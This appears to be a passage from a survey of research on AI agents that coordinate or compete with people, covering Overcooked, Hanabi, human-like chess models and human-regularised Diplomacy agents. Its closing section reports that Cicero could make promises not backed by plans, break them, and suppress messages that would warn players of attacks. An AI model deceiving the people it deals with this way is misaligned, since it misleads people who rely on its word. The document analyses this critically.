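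In their study, 73 people each played with six kinds of agent in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. The new agent had the highest average score, although it had trained in neither kitchen and four of the other five had trained in the one where they were tested. People also rated it as more adaptive and less frustrating than the others. Its play with other AI agents suggests one reason. In one Coordination Ring position, it tended to use the closest pot when its partner was well trained, but when its partner was poorly trained, it more often completed a soup in the other pot, which already held two onions.

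Kang and colleagues' method, State-Blocked Coordination, produces variety in another way, by penalizing partners during training for coming close to a randomly chosen situation, such as standing in a particular corridor. The partners have to find another way to do the job, and the main agent learns to work with them without knowing what they are avoiding. The table gives average scores from their experiments.

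| Layout | Self-play agents with copies | Self-play, cross-play | Fictitious Co-Play, cross-play | Cross-environment, cross-play | State-Blocked Coordination, cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 107 | 52 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 166 | 175 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 227 | 219 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 140 | 81 | 160 |

State-Blocked Coordination also scored highest in all five standard layouts when playing with 40 human participants. People collided with it less often and rated its teamwork higher. But Kang and colleagues tuned its settings separately for each layout and trained the cross-environment agent on variations of only five kitchens. Neither they nor Zhang and colleagues tested the other's method, so it is unclear which works better with people.

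Coordination is harder in larger teams because there are more ways to divide the work. In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) argue that training with varied partners is not enough in these teams, because an agent may rarely see good teamwork during training. Their method rewards actions that make a useful follow-up by a teammate more likely. If putting an onion on a counter raises the predicted chance of a follow-up from 30% to 50%, the agent earns a bonus of 0.2. It also earns a bonus when the team's play starts to resemble that of stronger teams from training. In a study of 30 people, who played in teams of two people and one agent, this method outperformed the alternatives that Sheng and Paleja tested.

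### Agents that write their own strategy

In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues reported that general-purpose language models could outperform these specialised methods on two difficult benchmarks. They gave each model the rules of a game and asked it to write a program that would cooperate well with independently written partners. The model could test and revise its program, but only by having the program play with copies of itself.

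On one Overcooked V2 layout, programs written by Claude Fable 5.1 averaged 200 points with copies of themselves and 196 in cross-play, where they were paired with programs from other runs. Programs written by GPT-6 Astra averaged 198 and 191, while ordinary self-play agents averaged 172 and 36. The models also did well in Yokai, a cooperative card game. In a version with imperfect memory, Claude's programs had a cross-play score of 6.9, while pairs of people averaged 5.7 over 25 games.

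These programs, like ordinary self-play agents, get feedback only from games with themselves, but the language model can take into account that the eventual partner will be a stranger, and what a stranger would find natural. It has also learned from vast amounts of human writing, so the method is not really free of human data. Memorised solutions are a less likely explanation, because when Chirra and colleagues asked GPT-6 Astra to name the six Overcooked V2 layouts, it got none right.

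People often agree on conventions before they play, and language models can read them. Chirra and colleagues gave the models a written set of beginner conventions used by human Hanabi players. When paired with a bot that follows these conventions, the resulting programs did better than earlier methods, but when playing among themselves they scored below the strongest agents. The researchers then used the programs to guide self-play training, which gave the best results both with that bot and with bots trained on records of human games. They did not test any of these agents with people.

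### Does cross-play predict success with people?

Researchers often use cross-play scores because human studies are slow and expensive. A low score suggests that agents will struggle with human partners, since agents that can't coordinate with others trained the same way are unlikely to coordinate with strangers. A high score is weaker evidence about how they will do with people, because agents could agree perfectly with each other on a habit that people do not share. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, ordinary self-play agents scored 500 with copies of themselves and 499 in cross-play in Asymmetric Advantages, the layout in which Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents waiting at the wrong pot, although the two teams used different versions of the game and different training.

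An agent's score also depends on which partners it is tested with. In *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson (2026) studied a game in which one player controls a spacecraft's main engine and the other its side thrusters. They created partners with human-like limits, including reaction delays of about 140 to 190 milliseconds. Every kind of agent they tested scored worst with these partners. Fictitious Co-Play agents averaged 280 with new partners of the kind they had trained with, but 233 with other kinds. Agents trained with the human-like partners did about as well as Fictitious Co-Play agents when both played with the same unfamiliar partners. Simmons and colleagues plan to test the agents with 100 people to see whether the cross-play rankings hold.

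### Good scores and good teammates

A team can also score well without the person liking the partner. In a 2021 Hanabi study led by Ho Chit Siu, people disliked a learned partner trained with Other-Play, even though it scored no worse than SmartBot, a rule-based partner that uses common human conventions. The study left open whether people would ever prefer a learned partner to a rule-based one.

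In 2025, Siu and colleagues had 241 participants each play four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing which agents they were, and then rate their teamwork. Off-belief agents received some of the highest ratings, above the rule-based agents. The Other-Play agent was rated about the same as SmartBot. People can therefore like learned partners, depending on how those partners were trained. The study did not include agents that imitate people or stay close to human play, because their developers had not released them.

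The participants earned more money for higher scores, yet their score with an agent only weakly predicted how they rated it. The correlation was 0.20 when an agent that moved at random was excluded, so differences in score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. An agent's score with unrelated AI agents had no statistically significant relationship with its rating, which is a problem for developers who use such scores to choose partners for people.

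Obvious mistakes seem to matter more. Participants could press a button when a move looked questionable. Of the presses after an agent played a card, 43% followed a card that the agent had enough information to identify as unplayable. Agents also got lower ratings if they more often discarded cards they had enough information to identify as playable. Siu and colleagues estimate that a one-percentage-point increase in these discards goes with a drop of 9 points on a 35-point scale. That estimate is uncertain because it comes from only seven kinds of agent, whose rates differed by at most about half a percentage point.

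In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) had 94 students play Hanabi with another person, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a six-point scale of cooperativity, the students rated the person 4.1 on average, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. The students found out whether each partner was human before they rated it, which may have affected the small difference between the person and the rule-based agent but cannot explain the much larger difference between the two artificial agents.

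This learned agent had trained with the rule-based agent instead of copies of itself, so avoiding self-play was not enough to make it a good partner for people. Agents trained with a single partner tend to do well with that partner and poorly with others.

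## Models of how people play

A program that stands in for people during training can resemble them in some ways but not others. Developers of models of human play have pursued four aims, each of which needs a separate test.

| Aim | Question | Usual test |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the next move | What will a person play here? | How often the model's favourite move is the one the person played |
| Match strength | Does the model win as often as a person at this level? | Results against opponents of known strength |
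| Reproduce errors | Does the model go wrong as often as people do, and in the same places? | How much its moves give away, compared with people's moves in the same positions |
| Imitate an individual | Does the model play like this person rather than like others at the same level? | Predictions of that person's moves, or a measure of style |

A model can be good at predicting people's moves but bad at reproducing how often they blunder, or the reverse. Suppose that in some chess position 60% of players at a certain level find the right move, and 10% make each of four blunders. A model that always plays the most common move matches people 60% of the time, the best score possible, but it never blunders. A model that picks moves at random in these proportions blunders as often as people do, but it matches a given player's move only 0.6² + 4 × 0.1² = 40% of the time.

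Most of this research uses chess because the free website Lichess publishes billions of its games along with the players' ratings. A rating rises with wins and falls with losses, and a player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 75%.

### Maia: human games and no search

The older way to make a suitable opponent for amateurs was to weaken a strong engine, usually by limiting how far ahead it searches, but a weakened engine's mistakes are mostly different from those people make. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020), in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, tested whether weakening an engine makes its moves more human. Stockfish, a leading engine, matched between 33% and 41% of the moves of Lichess players, and its stronger settings predicted even fairly weak players better than its weaker settings did. Leela, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, reached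 46%, but most versions predicted weak and strong players about equally well.

The researchers' own program, Maia, adapts AlphaZero's network design but trains on human games instead of self-play. They used behaviour cloning to train nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, on 12 million games each. Maia plays the move its network rates most likely, without looking ahead. Adding a search of just ten simulations made it 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate at predicting human moves, presumably because a search finds replies that an amateur would overlook.

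Each network did best on players close to the level it had learned from, with a top accuracy between 51% and 53%. No version of Stockfish or Leela could be targeted at a particular skill level in this way.

### Maia-2 and Maia-3

Nine separate networks can make inconsistent predictions, such as that players rated 1300 will find a move, players rated 1400 will blunder, and players rated 1500 will find it again. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single network that receives the board and both players' ratings. The ratings affect which features of the position the network gives weight to. In 27% of positions, Maia-2's probability for the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating, compared with 1% for the original networks. Average accuracy rose by about two percentage points, to 53%.

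Maia-2 also predicts that people play a little differently depending on their opponent's rating. Changing only the opponent's rating changed the predicted move in up to 6% of positions, compared with up to 22% when the player's own rating was changed.

*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) introduces Maia-3, a transformer that takes each of the 64 squares as a separate input and learns which squares affect each other in a given position, such as those of a rook and a distant piece on the same line. It also receives the seven previous positions, which Maia-2 did not use. On 884,049 test positions from Lichess, Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves, against 52.0% for Maia-2 and 51.6% for the original Maia. A version with 5 million parameters, under a quarter of Maia-2's size, still reached 55.4%, so the improvement does not come from a bigger network.

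### How to read 57.1%

Tang and colleagues point out that even the same player won't always make the same move in the same position, so the highest possible accuracy is far below 100%, though nobody knows exactly what it is. Some of the 43% of moves that Maia-3 fails to predict therefore reflect this variation rather than a misunderstanding of how people play.

Much of the 57.1% also comes from moves that almost any competent player would make, such as recapturing a piece. In Tang and colleagues' tests, Leela matched about 44% of human moves without having learned from human games. GPT-3.5, a general-purpose language model that OpenAI released in 2022, matched 53.7% in the positions used to test Maia-3. The differences in accuracy between models of human play are therefore small compared with the accuracy that programs built for other purposes also reach.

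How often a model predicts human moves correctly also depends on which players it is tested on. In *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*, Marcus (2026) found that Maia-3 matched 48% of moves by players rated 600 to 1000 and 63% of moves by players above 2600. Strong players are easier to predict because they choose the best move more often. Monroe and colleagues' test excluded opening moves, which players often memorize, and all moves after a player's clock first dropped below 30 seconds.

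Accuracy counts only the model's first choice, so a wrong prediction scores the same whether the model gave the person's actual move a 30% chance or almost none. Researchers also measure the probability the model gave to the actual move. In Marcus's test on blitz games, in which each player has only a few minutes, Maia-3's typical probability was 27.6%.

Finally, every test position comes from a game between people. When a model plays a whole game, its own moves help determine the positions it faces, and a few odd moves can lead to positions that its training data barely covers.

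### Too strong for beginners, too weak for experts

Marcus gives an extreme example of a good predictor that would make a bad opponent. Suppose a model always gives the right move a probability of 95% and divides the other 5% among bizarre blunders. Over 40 moves, it will make two blunders on average, and it will make none in only 13% of games. A strong opponent would win nearly all the games in which the model blunders.

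*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2025) describes Allie, a program that processes a chess game much as a language model processes text. From the players' ratings, the time limit and the moves so far, Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would spend on it, and who will win. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player had resigned, and almost never in positions where the player had continued.

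The researchers had Maia and several versions of Allie play 7,483 games against 2,412 people on Lichess. The table gives each program's performance rating and its average error across all levels of opponent.

| Program | Against players rated 1100 | Against players rated 2500 | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, using the network closest to the opponent's rating | 1251 | 2138 | 146 |
| Allie without search | 1134 | 2136 | 127 |
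| Allie with a fixed amount of search | 1180 | 2318 | 80 |
| Allie with search that varies with thinking time | 1196 | 2528 | 49 |

Without search, Allie fell 364 rating points short of the experts it was imitating. For this gap, the standard rating formula gives an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(364/400)), or 11%, which is what Allie scored against players above 2400. The last version ran more simulations in positions where it predicted that a person would think for longer, and it closed the gap. Despite this difference of almost 400 points in strength, move-matching accuracy, the standard measure of human-likeness, was nearly the same, at 55.9% for the last version and 55.7% without search.

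Search helps predict strong players' moves, although it hurt Maia's predictions, probably because strong players calculate more than amateurs do. Adding search to Allie improved its predictions of human moves only for players rated about 2300 and above. Carlson (2026), in *Matilda*, passed Maia-3's 16 most likely moves to Stockfish and trained a small network to re-rank them. This raised accuracy from 60.1% to 66.1% for players rated above 3000 in blitz. Below 2800, the improvement was under 1% on Carlson's main measure, but the program had engine results for few of those positions, so the comparison can't show how much calculation matters for those players.

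At the low end of the rating scale, clones tend to play better than the players they imitate. Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine* compares playing Maia 1100 to playing a committee of players rated 1100. The members make different mistakes, so their most common choice is often sound. In Zhang and colleagues' study, Maia achieved a performance rating of 1251 against opponents rated 1100.

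Go has a similar model. KataGo's *Extra Networks* lists a July 2024 network that KataGo's developers trained on human games to predict moves at every rank. According to the forum announcement *KataGo v1.15.x*, it can also imitate professionals from a particular year, as far back as 1800. It is less clear how well the network matches the strength of each rank. In the forum thread *Human-like KataGo v1.15.x models real strength?*, a beginner of about 18 to 20 kyu reports routinely beating it at settings as strong as 10 kyu (lower kyu numbers mean stronger players). This is one person's experience, and the poster wondered whether the settings were wrong.

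### A developer's comparison

Marcus built Chessbook-1, the program behind the training games on the commercial site Chessbook, because existing models did not match players' strength well enough. In October 2026 he compared it with Maia-3 and Allie 2.0, a much larger successor to Allie, and graded each out of 100.

| | Chessbook-1 | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting human moves | 96 | 85 | 99 |
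| Matching strength | 81 | 56 | 48 |
| Playing when short of time | 84 | 57 | 99 |
| Predicting thinking time | 98 | not available | 73 |
| Predicting the winner | 97 | 80 | 99 |

Marcus developed Chessbook-1, the product being tested, and chose both the tasks and how to turn results into grades. Chessbook-1 leads in matching strength, which Marcus built it to do. The move-prediction test is more informative because it used games from September 2026, after the training data of all three models ended, and because Marcus reports results that do not favour Chessbook-1. On blitz positions without time trouble, all three models predicted the next move about equally often, 57.3% to 57.5% of the time. The best predictors now differ more in strength and timing than in how often they guess the next move.

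### Making the same mistakes

People play worse when they are short of time, but the Maia models are trained without moves made under time pressure and do not receive the clock as an input. To measure what this leaves out, Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, trained two versions of a network based on Maia-3's design, both on the same games, including fast ones. Only one version received both players' clocks and the pace of recent moves.

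People with plenty of time made moves that lost an average of 60 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) compared with the engine's best move. With less than 5% of their time left, they lost 136. The version without a clock played worse than people who had plenty of time and better than people who had almost none, by 15 centipawns. The version with a clock stayed within a few centipawns of people throughout.

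The researchers then took positions in which people had been in severe time trouble. The people blundered in 11.6% of them, the version with a clock in 11.4%, and the version without one in 9.5%. When the researchers set the clock input to show plenty of time, the first version's rate on the same boards fell to 9.0%, so the clock information caused the extra blunders. Across all positions, including the clock raised move-matching accuracy by only 0.7 points. Dziwniel and Lu have not yet tested whether people find the program more human to play against.

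A model that makes the right number of mistakes may still make them for different reasons than people do. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) studied how Maia-2's internal activity changes when it simulates a weaker player. They chose positions in which Maia-2 blunders at a low rating setting and finds the best move at a high one. They trained simple classifiers to detect 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about 96% accurate, and this hardly varied with the rating setting, so even at its weakest setting the network still represented threats that its moves did not address.

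Next, the researchers retrained only the final layer, which turns the internal activity into a choice of move. At the lowest settings, this raised the share of best moves from 14.4% to 82.8%. Most of the gain remained when they trained the layer only on internal activity from the highest setting, so it did not come mainly from teaching the layer something new. Maia-2's internal activity therefore contained most of the information needed for a good move even when it played as a beginner.

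Real beginners may also notice threats and fail to act on them, but Jiao and colleagues did not compare the model with people. Whether beginners do this doesn't matter for a system that only needs a sparring partner, because only the partner's moves affect it. It matters more for a teaching program that practises on simulated students. If a hint helps Maia-2 play better as a beginner, the reason may be that the model already contained the relevant knowledge, and the same hint might not help a person who lacks it.

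### From a population to one person

A model that averages over many players may play like none of them. Suppose half the players at some level always attack and the other half always defend. A model given only the current board will assign each option a probability of 50% at every turn. Over ten turns, it will keep to one style in only about one game in 500 (2 × 0.5¹⁰), whereas every real player always does. A model that is also given earlier moves can match its predictions to the style played so far. This may be one reason accuracy improved substantially when Monroe and colleagues added the seven previous positions.

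A more direct solution is to train on one person's games. *Mixture of Masters* (2026) recounts that Maia's developers did this for 400 Lichess players. Carlson reports that these personal models gained 4 to 5 points of accuracy but needed at least 5,000 games per player, and that with about 1,000 games the ordinary Maia was often better. A later method, Maia4All, needs as few as 20 games. It first learns the styles of a set of prototype players with around 2,500 games each, then finds which of them a new player resembles and adjusts from there.

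Success is harder to measure for an individual than for a population. Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026), in *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, adapted Maia-2 to 16 chess champions, including Fischer and Kasparov. This raised average accuracy only from 45.0% to 45.5%, and adding search cut it to 26.3%. They also measured style by grouping moves by how they change the board, then comparing how often each group occurs in the champion's games and in the model's choices. A score of 0 means identical frequencies. Search improved this score from 0.141 to 0.101.

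The two measures can disagree because the second ignores where each move occurs. If a champion attacks in one position and defends in another, a model that does the reverse gets every move wrong but has the same frequencies. The second measure does detect something about individuals, since each champion's games resembled that champion's other games more than anyone else's. But Sogliuzzo and colleagues acknowledge that search may only have spread the model's moves more evenly, which could improve the score without improving the imitation. The 19-point fall in accuracy also makes it hard to call the result a better imitation of Fischer.

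### People respond to their opponent

The work described so far treats a person's play as fixed and learnable from past games. *Amadeus* (Hanna, 2026) tested whether this is enough to predict how two particular people will play against each other. Hanna modelled eight elite players, including Magnus Carlsen and Hikaru Nakamura, using only their games against others. The models then played each other, and Hanna compared the results with 1,609 real games between the same players.

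The models partly reproduced what happened in those games. One method came closer to the real balance of wins, draws and losses, and another to the real choice of openings. With the second method, matching each model to its own player fitted the real openings better than any of the other 40,319 possible matchings, so the models had learned something specific to each player. Hanna's experiment can't show whether the remaining errors arose because players prepare differently for particular rivals or just because the individual models were imperfect.

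A model of human play is further from its training data when the person it models is playing against a machine. Maia learned from games between people, and its inputs cannot indicate that the opponent is a program. But people change how they play against programs, as Shin Jin-seo and the Overcooked players in Carroll and colleagues' study did. A model of ordinary human Go would have assigned almost no probability to Kellin Pelrine's ring attack on KataGo, because people rarely play that way against each other.

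Developers could collect games between people and the finished program, then retrain the human model on those games. But if they also use the new model to improve the program, people will face a different opponent and may change their play again.

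## Staying close to human play in games of mixed interests

Developers can also use a model of human play as an anchor to keep a program near human habits while it learns to win. Researchers developed this method largely on Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe on the eve of the First World War. Only one player can win outright, but every player needs allies to make progress.

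The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins. Each turn, the players secretly write an order for every unit they own, then reveal them all at once. Units are equally strong, so an attack on a defended province needs support from another unit, which often belongs to someone else. In the full game, players negotiate in private before writing their orders, but their promises are not binding. In the *no-press* version, they can signal only through their moves.

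### Why self-play falls short

The scores in a game of Diplomacy add up to a fixed total, but two players can both gain at the expense of a third if they coordinate. Suppose France and Germany want to drive England out of Belgium. The attack works if France moves in with German support or if Germany moves in with French support. If both move in, they block each other, and if both offer support, nobody attacks. Either division of roles can work as a convention, and self-play can settle on one that people don't use.

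Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested this in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* with DORA, a Meta program that learned no-press Diplomacy without any human games. They first trained it on a two-player version, France against Austria, where the minimax guarantee applies in principle. After a statistical correction for luck, DORA averaged 78% over 26 games against top human players. It was still far from an equilibrium, since an attacker trained to beat it won 86% of games even against its most resistant version.

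DORA was then trained on the seven-player game. In the tests, one copy of an agent played against six copies of another, so an agent that does as well as its opponents scores one seventh, or 14.3%. SearchBot is an earlier program that plans ahead with networks trained on human games. The "human-start agent" also began with such networks and then improved through self-play.

| One copy of | Against six copies of | Score of the single agent |
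|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from another training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from another training run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-start agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-start agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-start agent | 2.2% |

SearchBot did not do well against six copies of DORA, so DORA was not simply weak. Almost any agent does badly when the other six players share a convention it hasn't learned, even if all seven were trained by the same method. Self-play that started from human games reached conventions that worked much better with human-like opponents.

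An agent that starts from human games can still drift away from human play. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, found that the human-start agent predicted only 37.8% of the orders in human games, and DORA predicted 29.1%.

### A penalty for leaving human play

An agent is *human-regularised* if it trains or searches with a penalty for departing from a policy learned from human play. Jacob and colleagues introduced a version named piKL, in which each player maximises

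U(π) = u(π) − λ × D(π‖τ)

Here π is the player's policy, and u(π) is its expected score given how the others play. The *anchor policy*, τ, comes from behaviour cloning on human games. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another:

D(π‖τ) = sum over all actions a of π(a) × log(π(a)/τ(a))

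The divergence is zero if the player copies the anchor exactly, and it grows as the player shifts probability to actions that people rarely choose.

The best policy has a simple form. Let Q(a) be the expected score from action a. Adding a little probability to a changes U at a rate of Q(a) − λ log(π(a)/τ(a)) − λ. At the best policy this rate is the same for every action, because otherwise moving probability from one action to another would raise U. Solving for π(a) gives

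π(a) ∝ τ(a) × exp(Q(a)/λ)

where ∝ means that the probabilities are then scaled to add up to 1.

Suppose action A has a value of 1.0 but people choose it only 5% of the time, while action B has a value of 0.8 and people choose it 95% of the time. The odds of A against B are then (0.05/0.95) × exp(0.2/λ).

| λ | Probability of A | Probability of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 94% |
| 0.1 | 28% | 72% |
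| 0.01 | almost 100% | almost 0% |

With λ = 0.1, copying people exactly gives an average score of 0.81 and no penalty. Always playing A gives a score of 1.0 but a penalty of 0.30, for a total of 0.70. The 28% mix gives a score of 0.856 and a penalty of 0.028, for a total of 0.828, which is higher than the total for either of the other two strategies.

The size of the difference in value also matters. If B were worth only 0.3, an agent with λ = 0.1 would play A 98% of the time. Under this rule, the agent therefore stays close to human play when the options have similar values and departs from it when following it would lose a lot of value. A drawback is that an action people never play keeps a probability of zero, no matter how good it is.

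In Diplomacy, Q(a) depends on what the other six players do, and they are choosing at the same time. piKL deals with this by repeating a short calculation before each move:

1. A network trained on human games proposes up to 30 likely actions for each player.
2. Each player draws an action from its current policy, and a second network estimates the value of the resulting position for everyone.
3. The algorithm updates Q(a), the average value of each action against what the others have played so far, and recomputes every player's policy.

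In early rounds, the algorithm uses a flatter version of the rule because the averages are still rough. This version approaches the formula above over more rounds.

Jacob and colleagues tested several values of the penalty weight λ in no-press Diplomacy. With λ = 0.1, piKL predicted human orders about as accurately as the cloned policy and scored 1.4 times as much against six copies of that policy. With λ = 0.001, it scored about 5% higher than search without a penalty against opponents that imitate people, and it predicted human orders about 6% more accurately.

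The same idea helps explain why search had made Maia worse at predicting amateur chess moves. In the search rule described earlier for KataGo, a constant of 1.1 multiplies the network's move probabilities. A larger constant keeps the search closer to those probabilities, much like a larger λ. With a constant of 2 and 50 simulations per move, search raised the accuracy of the Maia network for players rated 1900 from 53.2% to 54.3%. With a constant of 0.5, accuracy fell to 52.4%. For players rated 1100, the best constant was 5 and the gain was only 0.2 percentage points. With some settings, search predicted human moves better than the network alone and also won more than 90% of games against it.

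### Assuming that others are more human

Using a single λ means modeling all players as equally inclined to play like humans. *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) replaces it with a range of values. In this version, DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), each player draws a new λ in every round of the calculation. During matches, λ is usually drawn with equal probability from 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1.

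In the example above, a player with λ = 0.01 would choose the popular action B about once in 25 million turns. A player who draws λ from all four values would choose it 18% of the time, because λ is 0.1 in a quarter of rounds and the player chooses B in 72% of those. An agent that uses the range therefore prepares for strong opponents without ruling out the move people usually make.

The agent plans for this whole range of players but chooses its own action with λ = 0.0001, so the penalty hardly affects it. It can still follow human conventions, because doing so helps it when other people follow them too. Suppose an agent and an ally can each attack in the north or the south, and the attack succeeds only if both choose the same place. If the anchor gives a 90% chance that the ally will go north, the attack has a 90% chance of success if the agent goes north and a 10% chance if it goes south,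 so the agent goes north every time, even with no penalty.

DiL-piKL models people as avoiding their worst mistakes. Developers could instead assume that everyone else plays exactly like the cloned policy. The agent would then learn a best response to the clone, as the human-aware agent in Overcooked did. But clones blunder more than strong players do, and a best response can depend on those blunders.

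Bakhtin and colleagues used DiL-piKL both in training and in matches. They followed DORA's training method but replaced its equilibrium search with DiL-piKL and kept the anchor fixed throughout. They trained one agent, Diplodocus-Low, with λ values of 0.0001 and 0.1, and another, Diplodocus-High, with values of 0.01 and 0.1.

### The Diplodocus tournament

The researchers then ran a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one program and six people, who knew that a program was playing but not which player it was. The researchers paid participants by the hour instead of offering prizes, to give them less reason to collude. Four programs played 50 games each: DORA, the two versions of Diplodocus, and BRBot, which had learned a best response to the cloned policy.

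The table shows the ratings-based ranking among the 43 players, human and artificial, who played at least five games.

| Player | Rank | Average score | Standard error | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 27% | 4 | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 25% | 6 | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 26% | 4 | 50 |
| BRBot | 6 | 23% | 4 | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | 13% | 3 | 50 |

DORA, the only program that had learned nothing from people, scored far below the other three. The differences at the top are small compared with the standard errors. As Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge, the tournament does not prove that Diplodocus is better than the best humans, or even better than BRBot.

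The gap was wider in games between programs, where Diplodocus-Low scored 29%, Diplodocus-High 28%, BRBot 18% and DORA 13%. This test may have favoured Diplodocus, since five of the eight programs in the opposing pool also used DiL-piKL.

Three Diplomacy experts reviewed games by all four programs without knowing which was which. Each named one of the Diplodocus agents as the strongest, the most human-like and the one they would most like to cooperate with, but they disagreed about which one. One called Diplodocus-Low "exceptional", while another called it "very weak". Their comments on DORA fit the idea that it had learned the wrong conventions. One said it repeatedly played as if a neighbour would not attack, and another said it fought too many players at once without accounting for the fact that they would turn against it. BRBot offered support to nearly everyone, which one expert thought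 was no better than signalling nothing.

### Human-regularised Hanabi

The method also works in common-payoff games. The earlier Hanabi agents avoided private codes without using human data. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, instead started from about 240,000 games between people on the website BoardGameArena. Their method, piKL3, has three steps:

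1. Clone human play, then improve the clone with human-regularised search at several values of λ. The resulting model can imitate players of different skill. It averaged 21.8 to 22.7 points with copies of itself, compared with 19.7 for the original clone.
2. Train an agent to play well with this model, while a light penalty keeps the agent's choices close to human ones.
3. During real games, search ahead from the agent's policy with a heavy penalty for leaving it, so that the search overrules the agent mainly when it is about to make a disastrous mistake.

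In the first experiment, 56 volunteers of varying skill each played one game with piKL3, one with a human expert and one with a baseline agent that had learned a best response to the original clone. Nobody could discuss conventions beforehand. A team that lost all its lives scored zero.

| Volunteers | With human experts | With the baseline agent | With piKL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 56 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 17.2 |
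| 17 beginners | 9.1 | 14.8 | 14.5 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.6 | 19.5 | 18.5 |
| 14 experts | 23.1 | 16.9 | 19.3 |

The overall averages have standard errors of 1.3 to 1.5 points, so the lead over human experts is suggestive but not conclusive, and the difference between the two agents is negligible. Experts did much better with each other than with either agent, probably because they share well-known conventions and mostly play on websites other than the one that supplied the training data.

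Hu and colleagues then had experts alternate between the two agents for up to 20 games. The experts averaged 22.2 points with piKL3 and 21.2 with the baseline (p = 0.097), and got perfect scores in 32% of games with piKL3 and 23% with the baseline (p = 0.058). Both results favour piKL3 but miss the usual threshold for statistical significance. The baseline had also learned from human games, so the experiments compare a more careful use of human data with a simpler one. They don't show which of the three steps helped.

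The baseline's scores show the risk of relying too heavily on a clone. It averaged 23.2 points with its training clone, but only 16.7 with the volunteers.

### Cicero adds negotiation

In 2022 Meta extended these methods to the full game of Diplomacy, in which players negotiate in ordinary language. Self-play without human data would be useless here, since the agents would have no reason to invent English. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe Cicero, which combines a language model with human-regularised planning. It works as follows:

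1. A network trained on human games reads the board and Cicero's conversation with another player, and predicts what both will do. This prediction serves as the anchor policy, so a promise changes what Cicero expects.
2. DiL-piKL adjusts the prediction towards moves that would benefit the other player. Cicero then chooses its own move with a smaller λ than it uses for others.
3. Cicero's planned move is paired with a move that it would like the other player to make and that the other player might plausibly choose. A language model trained on messages from human games writes a message that fits this pair, called the *intent*.
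4. Filters discard messages that make no sense, contradict the intent or would lower the expected value of Cicero's plan.

Cicero replans whenever it sends or receives a message. In one example, it plays France and proposes to end a fight with England. If England agrees, Cicero predicts an 85% chance that England will withdraw, and it pulls back its fleet. If England replies that it can't trust France, Cicero predicts an attack, so it attacks Edinburgh with its fleet and keeps its armies on the coast to defend. If England agrees only on condition that Cicero also leave two provinces, Cicero pulls back the fleet but keeps the provinces, because leaving them would expose it too much.

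Cicero played 40 games in an online league against 82 people, who did not know they were playing against a program. Its average score was 25.8%, and it ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Its opponents averaged 12.4%, but the scores in each game sum to 100%, so Cicero's high score lowered theirs. A fairer comparison is with the 14.3% that an average player would get.

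The league results don't show how much Cicero's negotiating contributed. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played each other and only three could send messages. With the most helpful form of communication, those three gained an estimated 0.2 supply centres, and the true effect may have been zero. By comparison, playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres.

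Researchers ran 24 games of Diplomacy in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero and knew that some opponents were programs. Cicero won 20. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if everyone had been equally skilled. Before each round of negotiation, the people recorded their planned moves, which let the researchers see when a message had changed someone's mind. People adopted 21.1% of the new moves other people suggested, but 10.9% of those Cicero suggested. Cicero's strength therefore seems to come mostly from its planning. Its language model had only 2.7 billion parameters, so the result doesn't show how persuasive a current model would be.

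### Was Cicero honest?

Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had made Cicero "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". They did this in two main ways. One model labelled each human message with an intent, and they trained it on exchanges that a classifier judged truthful, so that the language model would learn to connect words with the moves they described. During games, Cicero also based each message on the move it was actually planning for that turn.

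These measures cover only part of what people mean by honesty. Cicero planned its own moves for the current turn, but a model that imitated human players supplied the intended moves for later turns. A promise about next year therefore did not have to reflect any plan. Cicero could also change its plan after making a promise, and one of the filters could block a message that would have warned a player of an attack. Intents described only moves, so they did not directly limit what Cicero wrote about anything else.

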